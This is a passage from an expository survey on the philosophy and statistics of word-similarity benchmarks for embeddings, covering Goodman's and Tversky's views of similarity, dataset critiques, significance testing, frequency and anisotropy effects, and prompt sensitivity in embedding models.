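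Goodman's answer is a piece of arithmetic. He treats a property as a class of things, so that being red means belonging to the class of red things. In a world that contains only a cup, a mug and a lorry, the cup and the mug belong together to two classes, the class of just those two and the class of all three. But the cup and the lorry also belong together to two classes, for the same reason. In a world of *n* things, each of the other *n* − 2 things can be either in or out of a class that contains a given pair, so every pair shares

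$$2^{n-2}$$

classes. Counting therefore never makes one pair more similar than another.

The arithmetic works only if every collection counts as a property, including the class whose only members are the cup and the lorry. Few people would say that membership in that class is something the two have in common. Goodman considers giving more weight to important properties, but replies that importance changes with the context and with people's interests, a point that matters more for a benchmark than the arithmetic does.

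His example is luggage at an airport. A bystander may notice the shape, size and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers about their destination and owner. Which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them. The problem arises even with something as simple as musical notes. Middle C is closer in frequency to the D beside it than to the C an octave higher, but a musician might well find the two Cs more alike.

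Saying in what respect two things are similar removes the ambiguity, but Goodman thinks it also makes the word "similar" unnecessary. If two bags both weigh 20 kilograms, one can say so without calling them similar.

Goodman also discussed how psychologists map colours and tones in the laboratory by having people compare them. He accepted that such a map can serve as a standard measure of similarity, but he doubted that anyone could check it against ordinary judgments, because nobody can say what the conditions of an ordinary judgment are. In his view the experiments create a measure of similarity more than they reflect one. By the same reasoning, the *SimLex-999* score for *cup* and *mug* shows how people rate the two words with a slider after reading certain instructions, rather than how similar the words already were.

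This relativity limits what a score means, but it is no reason to stop measuring. Goodman said that being relative doesn't disqualify a notion, since physicists speak of motion even though it depends on a frame of reference. He thought similarity was more problematic than motion, but still useful in everyday life.

### How comparing two things supplies the respects

The psychologists Douglas Medin, Robert Goldstone and Dedre Gentner replied to Goodman in *Respects for Similarity* (1993). They agreed that things are similar only in particular respects, but denied that somebody has to state those respects, because the two things compared usually determine them. When people are asked how similar two things are, they in effect work out in what ways the two are similar. Medin and colleagues informally asked people to list properties of candy bars, and nobody mentioned that cinemas sell them, but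 this was by far the most common answer when people compared candy bars with popcorn.

One of their experiments used ambiguous drawings, such as a shape that people could see as having either three or four prongs. Students tended to see three prongs when they compared it with a shape that clearly had three, and four when they compared it with one that clearly had four. On average, about 16 descriptions of an ambiguous drawing matched the drawing beside it and about 5 did not. In another experiment, 36 students rated pairs of words on paper and changed 34 of their ratings, raising 22 of them. This is what one would expect if people keep finding more things in common, but the numbers are too small to prove much.

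A pair of words can itself suggest the respect in which to compare them, which is a good answer to the charge that similarity is empty. People who see *cup–mug* on a rating form don't need to be told how to compare the two. But different pairs suggest different respects, and a benchmark puts them all on one scale, which makes its ranking harder to interpret. The linguist Charles Fillmore judged *acquit* similar to *clear* because they are synonyms, and similar to *convict* because they are alternatives of the same kind. He judged *apologize* similar to *forgive* because the aim of apologizing is to be forgiven.

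The respects in which people compare two words can also change when other words are in view. Medin and colleagues had 63 students rate the similarity of word pairs from 1 to 9, sometimes seeing one pair at a time and sometimes two pairs that shared a word. *Black–white* averaged 2.2 alone and 4.0 next to *black–red*. Their explanation is that people who see only black and white notice that they are opposites, while red draws attention to what black and white have in common. *Black–red* rose less, from 4.2 to 4.9.

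Changes like this matter to a benchmark mainly when they reverse the order of two pairs. When students saw each pair alone, *sunrise–sunset* scored 4.6 and *sunrise–sunbeam* 5.2, but when students saw all three words together, *sunrise–sunset* scored 6.4 and *sunrise–sunbeam* 5.7. Such reversals were rare, occurring in two of the eight sets of words with opposites and two of the thirty with metaphors, such as *skin–bark*. Only about half of the students rated a given set in each format, so some of the four reversals may be due to chance.

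Tversky found a larger effect when people chose which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Poland and Hungary were both communist at the time, so the first list probably made people think of political systems, while the second made them think of geography.

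Such effects can influence benchmark scores to some extent. The scores of antonyms in SimLex-999 may depend partly on the other pairs shown on the same page. MEN compares each pair with many others, which evens out the influence of any one neighbour but makes the pair's score relative to the rest of the list.

### Combining several likenesses into one score

Even when the respects of comparison are clear, someone has to combine them into one score. The philosopher Michael Morreau argues in *It Simply Does Not Add Up* (2010) that there is no good way to do this, using an example modelled on a well-known voting paradox. The version below compares a whale with a shark, a submarine and a cow.

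| Respect | Most like a whale | Next | Least like a whale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and surroundings | Shark | Submarine | Cow |
| Coming up for air | Submarine | Cow | Shark |
| Biology | Cow | Shark | Submarine |

A cow breathes air, as a whale does, while a shark takes its oxygen from the water. Suppose that whichever of two things is more like a whale in most respects is more similar to it overall. Then the shark is more similar to a whale than the submarine is, by two respects to one, the submarine is more similar than the cow, and the cow is more similar than the shark, so the ranking is circular.

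Morreau adapts the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting to show that the problem is general. Given some reasonable requirements, if overall similarity depends only on comparisons in particular respects, one of those respects must override all the others.

Tversky's model weights features and combines them into one score, so enough shared features can make up for a difference elsewhere. Morreau replies that generally nothing fixes how much similarity in one respect makes up for a difference in another. For example, nothing about whales determines how much likeness in shape makes up for a difference in breathing. He is arguing against philosophical theories that need overall similarity to exist independently of how anyone thinks about things. He accepts that everyday comparisons may depend on the features that people find salient.

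The argument is less of a problem for benchmarks, because their makers ask how people order the pairs, and people bring their own weights. But it is a reason not to treat the average rating as an estimate of some further fact about cups and mugs, the way the average of several people's guesses estimates the length of a table. A list of averages also cannot show whether raters put one pair above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first, because numbers always form a consistent order.

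If people relied on one underlying quantity, asking which of two things is more *different* from a third should reverse the answers to asking which is more similar. Tversky found a correlation of −0.98 between judgments of similarity and difference. But Medin and colleagues found correlations of only −0.67 and −0.70 for two sets of drawings, and people asked about similarity sometimes tended to choose the same drawing as people asked about difference. So the two questions are not interchangeable, although they clearly measure something in common.

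### Similarity for a purpose

Batchkarov and colleagues applied this kind of argument to benchmarks. They point out that all five datasets they studied are built on the assumption that each pair has one correct score, yet scores for the same pair vary greatly between datasets. On a scale from 0 to 1, *chicken–rice* scores 0.14 in SimLex-999 and 0.68 in MEN, and *man–woman* scores 0.33 and 0.84.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because *SimLex-999*'s raters judged similarity and MEN's judged relatedness. The scales also differ. A MEN score of 0.68 means that raters picked *chicken–rice* in 34 of 50 comparisons, and the score would probably be higher if the list had more unrelated pairs. Both datasets also rank *man–woman* above *chicken–rice*. The example is a good reason to say which benchmark a score comes from, but that doesn't require doubting that each benchmark measures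 something.

Batchkarov and colleagues' stronger argument is that how similar two phrases should be depends on the application. A program that separates favourable reviews of a play from unfavourable ones should treat "good acting" and "cluttered set" as very different, but a program that looks for theatre news should treat them as very similar, because both are strong signs of the topic. Even if people agreed completely on what the phrases mean, no single score would suit both programs. Batchkarov and colleagues conclude that words are not inherently similar or dissimilar, and that one can judge an embedding only in the context of an application.

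Faruqui and colleagues give an example from part-of-speech tagging, in which a program labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. A neural network that learns word vectors as part of this task may put *cat* and *man* close together because both are nouns. This helps with the task, but a similarity benchmark would count it as a mistake. They reasonably call this unfair, but their objection concerns embeddings trained for a particular task. They accept that embeddings trained on which words occur together should capture similarity in meaning, and that researchers can test them for it.

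Both examples show that the right similarity score depends on the purpose. A benchmark with a stated purpose may still be possible, and Batchkarov and colleagues still recommend word similarity as a quick, approximate check in the early stages of development. Their recommendation makes sense only if the similarity that raters judge overlaps with the kinds that applications need, which experiments can test.

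Hill and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend models of similarity for tasks such as machine translation, and models of relatedness for tasks such as sorting texts by topic. They argue for a general benchmark because developers often don't know what an embedding will be used for. Judging similarity can take rich knowledge of concepts, so they consider it a good proxy for the quality of a general-purpose model. This is plausible, but a demanding test can still be irrelevant to a particular task. Part-of-speech tagging, for example, depends little on recognizing that coffee is unlike a cup.

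### Whether human judgment is the right standard

The first problem Bakarov lists with evaluating embeddings is that the notion of "semantics" is obscure. Bakarov asks how anyone can define an evaluation for a model of meaning if nobody can properly define meaning. Researchers usually call an embedding good if it reflects their own understanding of meaning, but they don't know whether that understanding is correct. It is also unclear which of the many relations between words an embedding should reflect, and an embedding may lose points for capturing a relation that nobody has defined.

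People can measure something before they can define it. They used thermometers long before physicists could explain temperature. But they had reason to trust thermometers because different kinds gave similar readings, whereas *SimLex-999* and WordSim-353 often give conflicting scores to related pairs. Bakarov would still evaluate embeddings, and proposes to count any comparison with data that might carry information about word meaning. How far to trust each comparison would then depend on how plausible it is that its data carry such information.

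In *Intrinsic Evaluations of Word Embeddings*, Gladkova and Drozd (2016) question whether embeddings should match human judgments at all. They argue that intrinsic tests assume what they call interpretability, which means that a good embedding gives results that make sense in terms of traditional linguistic categories. But embeddings are trained on text, which is a distorted record of the world. For example, writers are more likely to mention a man biting a dog than a dog biting a man. So even the best possible embedding would probably not match a person's concepts exactly.

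Raters also have no principled basis for some comparisons. In WordSim-353, *money–dollar* scores 8.42 and *tiger–mammal* scores 6.85. Each pair consists of a thing and a broader category, and Gladkova and Drozd see no theoretical reason to rate one pair above the other. They suspect that raters respond to how common the words are, how typical the example is and how quickly one word brings the other to mind.

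Gladkova and Drozd also compared the vectors of ten felines, including *lion*, *lynx* and *puma*, with those of ten random words. The feline vectors had far more in common, and Gladkova and Drozd think they share more features than a dictionary lists. Some of these features may reflect an unnamed category that the program formed from neighbouring words such as *jump*, *stretch*, *hunt* and *purr*. Tests limited to familiar categories would not detect it.

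Features that nobody can identify are more of a problem for tests of what the individual numbers in a vector mean. Word-similarity benchmarks use only the cosine between vectors. If an unidentified feature brings *lynx* and *puma* closer together, and people rate them as similar, the feature can improve the embedding's score. It lowers the score only if it makes the order of the pairs less like the human one. That difference from human judgment would be a real fault in a thesaurus, because people have to find its suggestions sensible, but it may not matter in a program that uses the vectors only as input to another calculation.

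### Words with several senses

WordSim-353 gives *bank–money* a score of 8.5. Faruqui and colleagues point out that this score assumes the financial sense of *bank*, although the word can also mean the land beside a river. Gladkova and Drozd similarly ask whether *apple* should be closer to *pear* or to *computer*. The cosine depends largely on which sense is more common in the training text, so a higher cosine for either pair is not evidence of a better or worse embedding.

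A simplified example shows how much this can matter. Let the first number in each vector represent financial contexts and the second represent contexts about rivers, so that *money* is (1, 0) and *shore* is (0, 1). If 80% of the uses of *bank* are financial, its vector is (0.8, 0.2), and

$$\cos(\textit{bank},\textit{money}) = \frac{0.8}{\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.2^2}} \approx 0.97$$

If only 20% are financial, the vector is (0.2, 0.8) and the cosine falls to 0.24. Both embeddings represent their text equally well, but the second looks much worse when compared with a human score of 8.5.

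With an even split, the cosine is 0.71 for both *bank–money* and *bank–shore*. It can't be higher for both, because *money* and *shore* are at right angles, so moving *bank* towards one moves it away from the other. But if Medin and colleagues are right that each word in a comparison affects how people interpret the other, *money* brings out one sense of *bank* and *shore* brings out another, so raters can give both pairs high scores.

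A test set can leave out ambiguous words, as BLESS does. Gladkova and Drozd object that this would severely limit the test, because common words tend to have more senses, and that a word with one sense in one collection of texts may have several in another. They regard ambiguity as a normal property of words, and criticize the tests for ignoring it by presenting words out of context and relying on cosine similarity.

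*SimLex-999* also presents its words without sentences, and although it leaves out words such as *run*, it still includes nouns with several meanings. The simpler design has a practical advantage for embeddings with one vector per word, because adding sentences would have changed the human ratings but not the cosines.

### Rating words in context

The Stanford contextual dataset, which Huang and colleagues published in 2012, has about 2,000 word pairs and shows each word in a passage of text. Faruqui and colleagues explain that *bank* and *money* should get a low score if *bank* appears in a passage about the east bank of a river and *money* in one about money laundering.

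Huang and colleagues used the dataset to test whether it helps to give each word several vectors, one for each group of similar contexts. With one vector per word, ρ was 0.59. It rose to 0.63 when they averaged the similarities between all the vectors of the two words, and to 0.66 when they gave more weight to the vectors that suited the passages. More than half of the improvement therefore came from having several vectors, without using the passages.

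Word-in-Context, a dataset that Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados published in 2019, tests whether a system can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. An embedding with one vector per word always gives a cosine of 1 between the two uses, so on its own it can do no better than guessing, which is right 50% of the time. People get about 80% right. In the original tests, the best system got about 65% using BERT, a language model that computes a word's vector from the whole sentence. Later models came close to the human level.

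The yes-or-no question avoids putting different relations on one scale. But the correct answers come from dictionaries and similar resources, and Gladkova and Drozd warn that dictionaries are incomplete and partly subjective. In some of the 20% of cases that people get wrong, they may be distinguishing between two senses differently than these resources do.

*CoSimLex* keeps graded ratings. People rate the similarity of each pair of words in two passages, so the pair has two gold-standard scores, one for each passage. A system must predict how the context changes the score.

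Language models such as BERT suit these datasets, but they are awkward to test on the older benchmarks because they have no single vector for *bank*. Researchers can give the model the word on its own, as Vulić and colleagues did, but this is an unusual input for a model trained on running text. They can also average the word's vectors from many sentences, but the vector for *bank* then mixes finance and rivers again, in proportions that depend on the sentences they choose. A model's score can depend on the method, so a low ρ doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned little about the words.

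Context helps settle which sense of a word the writer means, but it can leave the purpose of the comparison open. "Good acting" and "cluttered set" are both clear phrases. They are similar for the purpose of finding theatre news but different for sorting opinions, and reading the whole review wouldn't change that. Even if a model computes a new vector for each phrase in each review, the two vectors still have only one cosine, so a system that serves both purposes has to use the vectors in some other way.

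## What happens between the vectors and the reported score

Even if a benchmark's ratings are sound and its raters judged exactly what its users want to measure, the reported score still depends on how many pairs the list has, which settings the researcher tried first and how they compared the vectors. With newer models, it also depends on the exact text the researcher entered. Any of these can change ρ by more than the small gaps researchers often use to claim that one embedding is better than another.

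### How much the score depends on the choice of pairs

The pairs in a benchmark are a small sample of those its makers could have chosen. Batchkarov and colleagues used the bootstrap to estimate how much ρ would vary with a different sample. They trained word2vec on Wikipedia. Then they drew 353 pairs at random from the 353 in WordSim-353, putting each pair back after drawing it, and computed ρ for the resulting sample. They repeated the sampling and scoring 500 times. Each sample contained some pairs two or three times and left out about 37% of the original pairs. They did the same for four other benchmarks, and for an embedding made of random numbers.

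| Benchmark | Pairs | word2vec: mean ρ ± standard deviation | Lowest and highest | Random vectors: mean ρ ± standard deviation | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-30 | 30 | 0.71 ± 0.12 | 0.29, 0.95 | −0.01 ± 0.19 | −0.53, 0.55 |
| RG-65 | 65 | 0.72 ± 0.06 | 0.50, 0.87 | 0.08 ± 0.11 | −0.28, 0.41 |
| WordSim-353 | 353 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.53, 0.75 | −0.08 ± 0.05 | −0.24, 0.10 |
| SimLex-999 | 999 | 0.31 ± 0.03 | 0.23, 0.39 | 0.01 ± 0.03 | −0.09, 0.12 |
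| MEN | 3,000 | 0.67 ± 0.01 | 0.64, 0.70 | −0.02 ± 0.02 | −0.08, 0.04 |

The standard deviation of a correlation is roughly $(1-\rho^2)/\sqrt{n}$ for *n* pairs, so halving it takes about four times as many pairs. With only 30 pairs, random numbers sometimes scored 0.55 and word2vec sometimes scored 0.29, so an unlucky choice of pairs could put a worthless embedding ahead of a good one.

The bootstrap probably understates the real uncertainty somewhat. It treats pairs as independent, but *tiger* appears in several WordSim-353 pairs, and a poor vector for *tiger* affects all of them. It also keeps the human ratings fixed, but Welty and colleagues found that new ratings of the same pairs can change a score considerably.

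The bootstrap also can't show how an embedding performs on words unlike those in the benchmark. Batchkarov and colleagues point out that the lists mostly contain common words, without spelling variants, technical terms or names (though WordSim-353 has a few names, such as *Maradona*). An embedding in practical use covers tens or hundreds of thousands of words.

### Comparing two embeddings on the same pairs

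Swivel, an embedding method published in 2016, scored less than 0.02 away from word2vec on WordSim-353, SimLex-999 and MEN. Batchkarov and colleagues suggest that such differences may well be due to chance, since the standard deviations in their table are about as large. But those standard deviations measure how much one embedding's score varies from sample to sample. A sample with many difficult pairs will lower both embeddings' scores, and the difference between them may hardly change.

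Diedenhofen and Musch (2015) explain in *cocor* that comparing two correlations requires testing the difference directly, with a test that suits how the data overlap. Here both correlations use the same human scores for the same pairs, and a common choice for this case is Steiger's (1980) test.

Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the two embeddings' correlations with the human scores, $r_{12}$ the correlation between the two embeddings' cosines, and *m* the square of the average of $r_1$ and $r_2$. The test starts by converting each correlation to $Z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, which stretches the scale near 1, where correlations vary less by chance. The rest of the test, as set out in the software documentation *Compare two overlapping correlations based on dependent groups*, amounts to

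$$z = (Z_1 - Z_2)\sqrt{\frac{n-3}{2(1-c)}}, \qquad c = \frac{(1-2m)(2r_{12}-m) + m\,r_{12}^2}{2(1-m)^2}$$

Here *c* estimates how much the two scores vary together by chance. If two embeddings are equally good, *z* falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time, and researchers usually call the difference between the scores significant when it does.

Two embeddings might score 0.70 and 0.66 on WordSim-353. If their cosines correlate at 0.9, then *c* is 0.82 and *z* is 2.34, so the difference is significant. If their cosines correlate at only 0.5, then *c* is 0.27 and *z* is 1.15, and the same difference could easily be due to chance. Readers of a paper that gives only the two scores can't tell which is the case.

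According to Faruqui and colleagues, papers on word embeddings have consistently left out significance tests. Rastogi, Van Durme and Arora (2015), in *Multiview LSA*, gave a simpler check for readers who have only the published scores. For each benchmark, they calculated the minimum difference between two scores required for significance at the 5% level. This minimum depends on how strongly one assumes the two embeddings' cosines correlate.

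| Benchmark | Cosines correlate at 0.5 | At 0.7 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-30 | 0.306 | 0.239 | 0.138 |
| RG-65 | 0.206 | 0.160 | 0.092 |
| WordSim-353 | 0.087 | 0.067 | 0.039 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.052 | 0.040 | 0.023 |
| Rare Words | 0.036 | 0.028 | 0.016 |
| MEN | 0.030 | 0.023 | 0.013 |

A difference below Rastogi and colleagues' threshold can be significant, although they say it never can. The threshold is the smallest gap that is significant at every level of score, including scores near zero, where Steiger's test is least sensitive. Published embeddings score much higher. On WordSim-353, scores of 0.700 and 0.665 give a *z* of 2.05 if the cosines correlate at 0.9, so the gap of 0.035 is significant even though the threshold is 0.039. A gap below the threshold is therefore not enough reason to dismiss a result without running the test.

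The thresholds are still a useful rough guide, especially for the small lists. In Rastogi and colleagues' own results, word2vec scored 0.785 on MC-30 and GloVe, another popular embedding, scored 0.705. That gap of 0.08 is not significant, since Steiger's test gives a *z* of only 1.45 even if the cosines correlate at 0.9. On MEN, a gap of 0.015 can be significant, so the doubts about Swivel are better founded for the other two benchmarks.

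A statistically significant difference on MEN may still be too small to matter to users of the embedding. It also applies only to the two sets of vectors compared, not to the methods that produced them. Word2vec starts from random numbers, so training it twice on the same text gives two embeddings with slightly different scores. To show that one method is better than another, researchers would have to train each several times.

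### A check that adds noise to the vectors

Batchkarov and colleagues also proposed checking the benchmarks by deliberately damaging an embedding, since a good benchmark should give a damaged embedding a lower score. They added a random number between −*n* and *n* to every entry of every word2vec vector and raised *n* in steps from 0 to 3. The vectors had an average length of 2.4, so at the highest setting a single entry could change by more than the length of a typical vector. For a benchmark to pass, ρ had to fall at every step and approach zero as the noise overwhelmed the original vectors.

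As the noise increased, ρ fell steadily towards zero on MEN. It followed a similar pattern on WordSim-353 and SimLex-999, with more variation. On MC-30 and RG-65, it sometimes rose, and Batchkarov and colleagues concluded that both datasets had failed the check.

In *A Critique of a Critique of Word Similarity Datasets*, Le (2017) repeated the procedure with artificial word vectors and artificial benchmarks of the same sizes. Batchkarov and colleagues had not reported how many times they drew new noise at each step. With five draws, Le's graph looked much like theirs, with occasional rises for the two small lists. As Le increased the number of draws to 500, the lines for the small lists became smoother and approached the line for MEN. In some runs with 500 draws, but not all, the artificial MC-30 or RG-65 passed the check perfectly.

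Le's argument is convincing because the small artificial lists failed the check even though they had no confused raters or badly chosen pairs. Failing is therefore not evidence of those faults. The check seems to reflect only the number of pairs, which anyone can count without it. Le suggests that a useful version would also have to depend on other properties, such as how common the words are and how widely the similarity scores range.

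The small lists are still poor tests. The downward trend appears when scores are averaged over 500 draws of noise, but a researcher with a new embedding usually has one set of vectors and gets one score. On 30 pairs, a damaged embedding can easily score higher than an intact one, which Le does not dispute.

### Choosing settings on the test pairs

The settings used to train an embedding, such as the number of entries in each vector and the width of the context window, can matter as much as the method. On Rare Words, Rastogi and colleagues got 0.253 using raw counts of how often words occur together, 0.311 using the logarithms of those counts and 0.378 using their fourth roots. Researchers who tune their own method but run a rival with its default settings can therefore produce a large difference that has little to do with the methods.

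Machine learning researchers normally split their data into sets for training, choosing settings and final testing. Word-similarity benchmarks have no standard split. Faruqui and colleagues point out that a researcher who adjusts an embedding until it does well on a benchmark is therefore tuning it on the test data.

The best of many scores is also partly due to luck. If twenty settings are equally good and their scores vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest score will be about 0.04 above the average. A significance test won't correct for this if the paper reports only the highest score.

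Splitting each benchmark into tuning and test sets would help, but the benchmarks are small. The ten that Faruqui and colleagues list have only 781 pairs on average, and half a list gives a less stable score. Results also can't be compared if researchers each make their own split. Faruqui and a colleague had earlier tuned an embedding on one benchmark and tested it on the others. Other researchers have chosen the settings that do best on average over many tasks, or that beat an existing embedding on the most tasks. Rastogi and colleagues used a single group of settings for all their final results.

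If embeddings are tuned on one list and tested on another, the two lists should contain different pairs but measure the same thing. All the pairs in MC-30 come from RG-65, so tuning on RG-65 and testing on MC-30 leaves no unseen pairs for the test. Tuning on MEN selects settings that favour relatedness, which may not suit SimLex-999 because it measures similarity.

### Word frequency and hubs

Training programs update the vectors of common words more often, which tends to make those vectors longer. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length, but a vector's direction can also encode how common its word is, so word frequency can still affect the similarity score.

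*Evaluation methods for unsupervised word embeddings* (Schnabel, Labutov and colleagues, 2015) tested whether word vectors contain information about word frequency, even when all have the same length. A simple classifier trained on the vectors distinguished common words from rare ones better than chance for all six embeddings tested. For two of them, including GloVe, it was nearly always right when the cutoff between rare and common was at most 1,000 occurrences. GloVe and a version of word2vec, the two embeddings that did best on similarity benchmarks, differed greatly in how much frequency information they contained. Schnabel and colleagues concluded that most of these differences come from the embedding methods rather than from the language itself.

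They then looked up the 1,000 nearest neighbours of each word in WordSim-353 and noted how common each neighbour was. For Collobert and Weston's embedding, the neighbours' average frequency rank (1 for the most common word in the text) rose with their place in the list of neighbours, roughly as

$$\text{frequency rank} \propto (\text{place in the list})^{0.17}$$

Since $1000^{0.17}$ is about 3.2, the thousandth neighbour was on average about three times as far down the frequency ranking as the first. Common words therefore tended to rank as closer neighbours than rare ones.

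Faruqui and colleagues describe this result differently, saying that the frequency rank of a word's neighbours follows the word's own frequency rank to the power 0.17, so that words of similar frequency end up close together. The experiment can't show this, because Schnabel and colleagues averaged over all the words they had looked up, both common and rare. It shows only that common words tend to be near the top of other words' neighbour lists.

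Some words also become hubs, which have a high cosine with many other words. Hubs matter to a benchmark because ρ depends on comparisons between pairs that share no word. If *banana* is a hub and *dog* is not, *banana–apple* may get a higher cosine than *dog–cat* even if *apple* is the closest fruit to *banana* and *cat* is the closest animal to *dog*. Schnabel and colleagues object more generally that each word produces its own ranking of all the other words, and cosines from different rankings need not be on the same scale. Researchers have found ways to reduce the effect of hubs when searching for a word's nearest neighbours, but Faruqui and colleagues note that it is unclear whether these also help to score separate pairs.

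Some of the influence of frequency may be legitimate. Schnabel and colleagues point out that people also process common words differently from rare ones. Human ratings may therefore depend on frequency too, and an embedding's score could rise or fall because of a bias it shares with the raters.

With BERT, which computes a new vector each time a word occurs, frequency seems to have the opposite effect. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that the more common a word was in BERT's training text, the lower the cosine between two of its uses. They used the Word-in-Context sentences and analysed same-meaning and different-meaning pairs separately, so the human labels could not explain the effect. The effect also remained after they controlled for each word's number of senses.

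They then counted two uses of a word as having the same meaning if their cosine was above 0.8, the cutoff that worked best on the training examples. For the most common tenth of the words, this method classified 25% of the examples as having the same meaning, while people classified 54% that way. The researchers attribute the gap to BERT spreading out the vectors of common words more widely. For each of 39,621 words, they took ten uses and measured the radius of the smallest sphere containing the ten vectors. The radius correlated at 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency.

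Word frequency had much less effect on overall agreement with human ratings. On the Stanford contextual dataset, BERT's cosines explained 44.3% of the variation in those ratings, and adding word frequency raised this only to 44.6%. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that a simple correction can't solve the problem. It may also mean that the problem is small across the dataset and serious mainly for very common words.

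### When a few dimensions dominate the cosine

Cosine can also fail when one or two entries of the vectors are much larger than the rest. The invented vectors from the start were (4, 3, 0) for *tea*, (3, 4, 0) for *coffee* and (0, 3, 4) for *lorry*. Their cosine is 0.96 for *tea* and *coffee* and 0.36 for *tea* and *lorry*. Suppose the vectors also had a fourth entry that has nothing to do with meaning and is 20 for *tea*, 5 for *coffee* and 20 for *lorry*. The first cosine would drop to 0.85 and the second would rise to 0.96, reversing the order. The first three entries are unchanged, but the fourth now largely determines the cosine.

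A rank-based measure is less affected by this, because a huge entry counts only as the largest in its vector. Ranking the four entries within each vector and computing the Spearman correlation between the ranks gives 0.8 for *tea* and *coffee* and 0.2 for *tea* and *lorry*.

In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) tested how often this matters, using 19 models, 19 similarity measures and seven datasets of sentence pairs. Parupudi called a model crowded if a single dimension held more than 1% of the total variance in its vectors. (With 768 dimensions, an equal share would be about 0.13%.) On the nine crowded models, the best alternative to cosine raised the Spearman correlation with the correct answers by 0.055 on average, and a rank-based measure achieved nearly all of this gain. On the other ten, the best alternative gained only 0.001.

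Most of the crowded models were plain language models, while most of the others were trained so that cosine would reflect similarity. Either crowding or the lack of this training could therefore explain why other measures beat cosine on some models, but Parupudi found two exceptions that helped separate the explanations. Other measures beat cosine on E5-Mistral, which is crowded despite having had the training, and brought no benefit on multilingual BERT, which is not crowded even though it lacked the training. When Parupudi removed the dominant directions from the crowded models' vectors, cosine recovered and the advantage of the other measures nearly disappeared. This is good evidence that crowding is the cause, although removing a direction also removes any other information it carries.

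*Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) proposes another measure, based on the order of a vector's entries, and reports that it consistently beats cosine on sentence-similarity benchmarks. Parupudi's results suggest that such gains should depend on the model. Both studies used sentences, but Mu and Viswanath (2018) found the same kind of crowding in word embeddings, where a few directions dominate, and proposed removing those directions. Comparing a crowded embedding with an uncrowded one by cosine can make the crowded one look as if it encodes less than it does.

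### How the input text changes the scores of newer models

Companies now sell text-embedding models that turn a whole sentence or document into one vector, mainly for search. These models also accept a single word, though this may be an unusual input. Ranjan (2025), in *One Word Is Not Enough*, tested seven of them on three benchmarks with eight versions of the input. Four versions were the word alone, with or without spaces around it. The other four added text, as in "the word dog", "word: dog", "meaning: dog" and "Represent the semantic concept: dog".

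The table gives ρ for the bare word and for whichever of the eight versions scored highest.

| Model | SimLex-999: bare, best | WordSim-353: bare, best | MEN: bare, best |
|---|---|---|---|
| embed-english-v3.0 (Cohere) | 0.600, 0.692 | 0.715, 0.758 | 0.749, 0.759 |
| text-embedding-3-small (OpenAI) | 0.502, 0.671 | 0.650, 0.744 | 0.739, 0.836 |
| text-embedding-3-large (OpenAI) | 0.566, 0.654 | 0.723, 0.811 | 0.784, 0.855 |
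| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 0.568, 0.650 | 0.723, 0.805 | 0.738, 0.819 |
| voyage-3 (Voyage AI) | −0.071, 0.587 | −0.078, 0.715 | 0.096, 0.826 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.536, 0.576 | 0.744, 0.761 | 0.774, 0.805 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (Alibaba) | 0.286, 0.567 | 0.356, 0.542 | 0.439, 0.708 |

Voyage-3 scores near zero on SimLex-999 with bare words (−0.071), but reaches 0.587 with a prompt and overtakes all-mpnet-base-v2. OpenAI's smaller model ranks fifth with bare words and second when each model gets its best prompt. A ranking of these models therefore partly reflects how well each one handles a particular input.

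Ranjan chose the best version on the same pairs used for the final score, so these gains partly reflect tuning on the test data. But selection doesn't explain all of them, because using "meaning: dog" for every model gives higher scores than the bare word in 19 of the 21 cases in the full results, and the other two scores are only about 0.01 lower.

But no prompt helps every model on every benchmark. The prompt "Represent the semantic concept" gives OpenAI's larger model its best score on all three benchmarks, but it lowers all-mpnet-base-v2 from 0.744 to 0.651 on WordSim-353. Just adding a space before each word raises Qwen3 from 0.286 to 0.495 on SimLex-999 and lowers OpenAI's larger model from 0.723 to 0.551 on WordSim-353. Ranjan suggests this is probably because some models split text into units that include the preceding space, so a word with a space before it is a different input from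 the same word without one.

Ranjan describes the best scores as a new record for embeddings that use no outside knowledge. The study compares 0.692 on SimLex-999 with 0.48 for its best older embedding, but leaves out the 0.56 that an embedding trained on running text had reached by 2016. The companies don't publish what they trained their models on, so it is hard to know whether the training text included thesauri or the benchmark itself, which has been public since 2014.

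### Replacing cosine with a classifier's mistakes

In *Rethinking Word Similarity*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025) kept the vectors but changed how they are compared. Their method, Word Confusion, measures how easily a classifier mistakes one word for another. They train the classifier to identify words such as *red*, *green* and *blue* from the vectors BERT computes for them in sentences. Then they give it a vector for *burgundy*. The probability it assigns to *red* is the similarity of *burgundy* to *red*.

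For the benchmarks, they trained the classifier on Wikipedia sentences to choose among all the words in the list. To score a pair, they averaged BERT's vectors for one word over its sentences and took the probability the classifier assigned to the other word.

| Comparison of BERT vectors | MEN | WordSim-353 | SimLex-999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Word Confusion | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

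The gains on MEN and WordSim-353 are significant by Rastogi and colleagues' thresholds, even if the two measures correlate at only 0.5. On SimLex-999, the gain of 0.05 is significant by Steiger's test if the measures correlate at 0.7 but not if they correlate at 0.5. The data are also in some doubt, because Zhou and colleagues describe WordSim-353 as having 2,000 pairs when it has 353.

Unlike cosine, the method can give different results depending on the order of the words. The classifier is more likely to mistake *cat* for *animal* than *animal* for *cat*, which fits Tversky's findings about people. The benchmarks can't measure this difference because they have only one score for each pair. The result also depends on which other words the classifier can choose. Its probabilities must add up to 1, so adding *mug* and *glass* as choices could lower the similarity of *cup* to *coffee* without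 any change in BERT.

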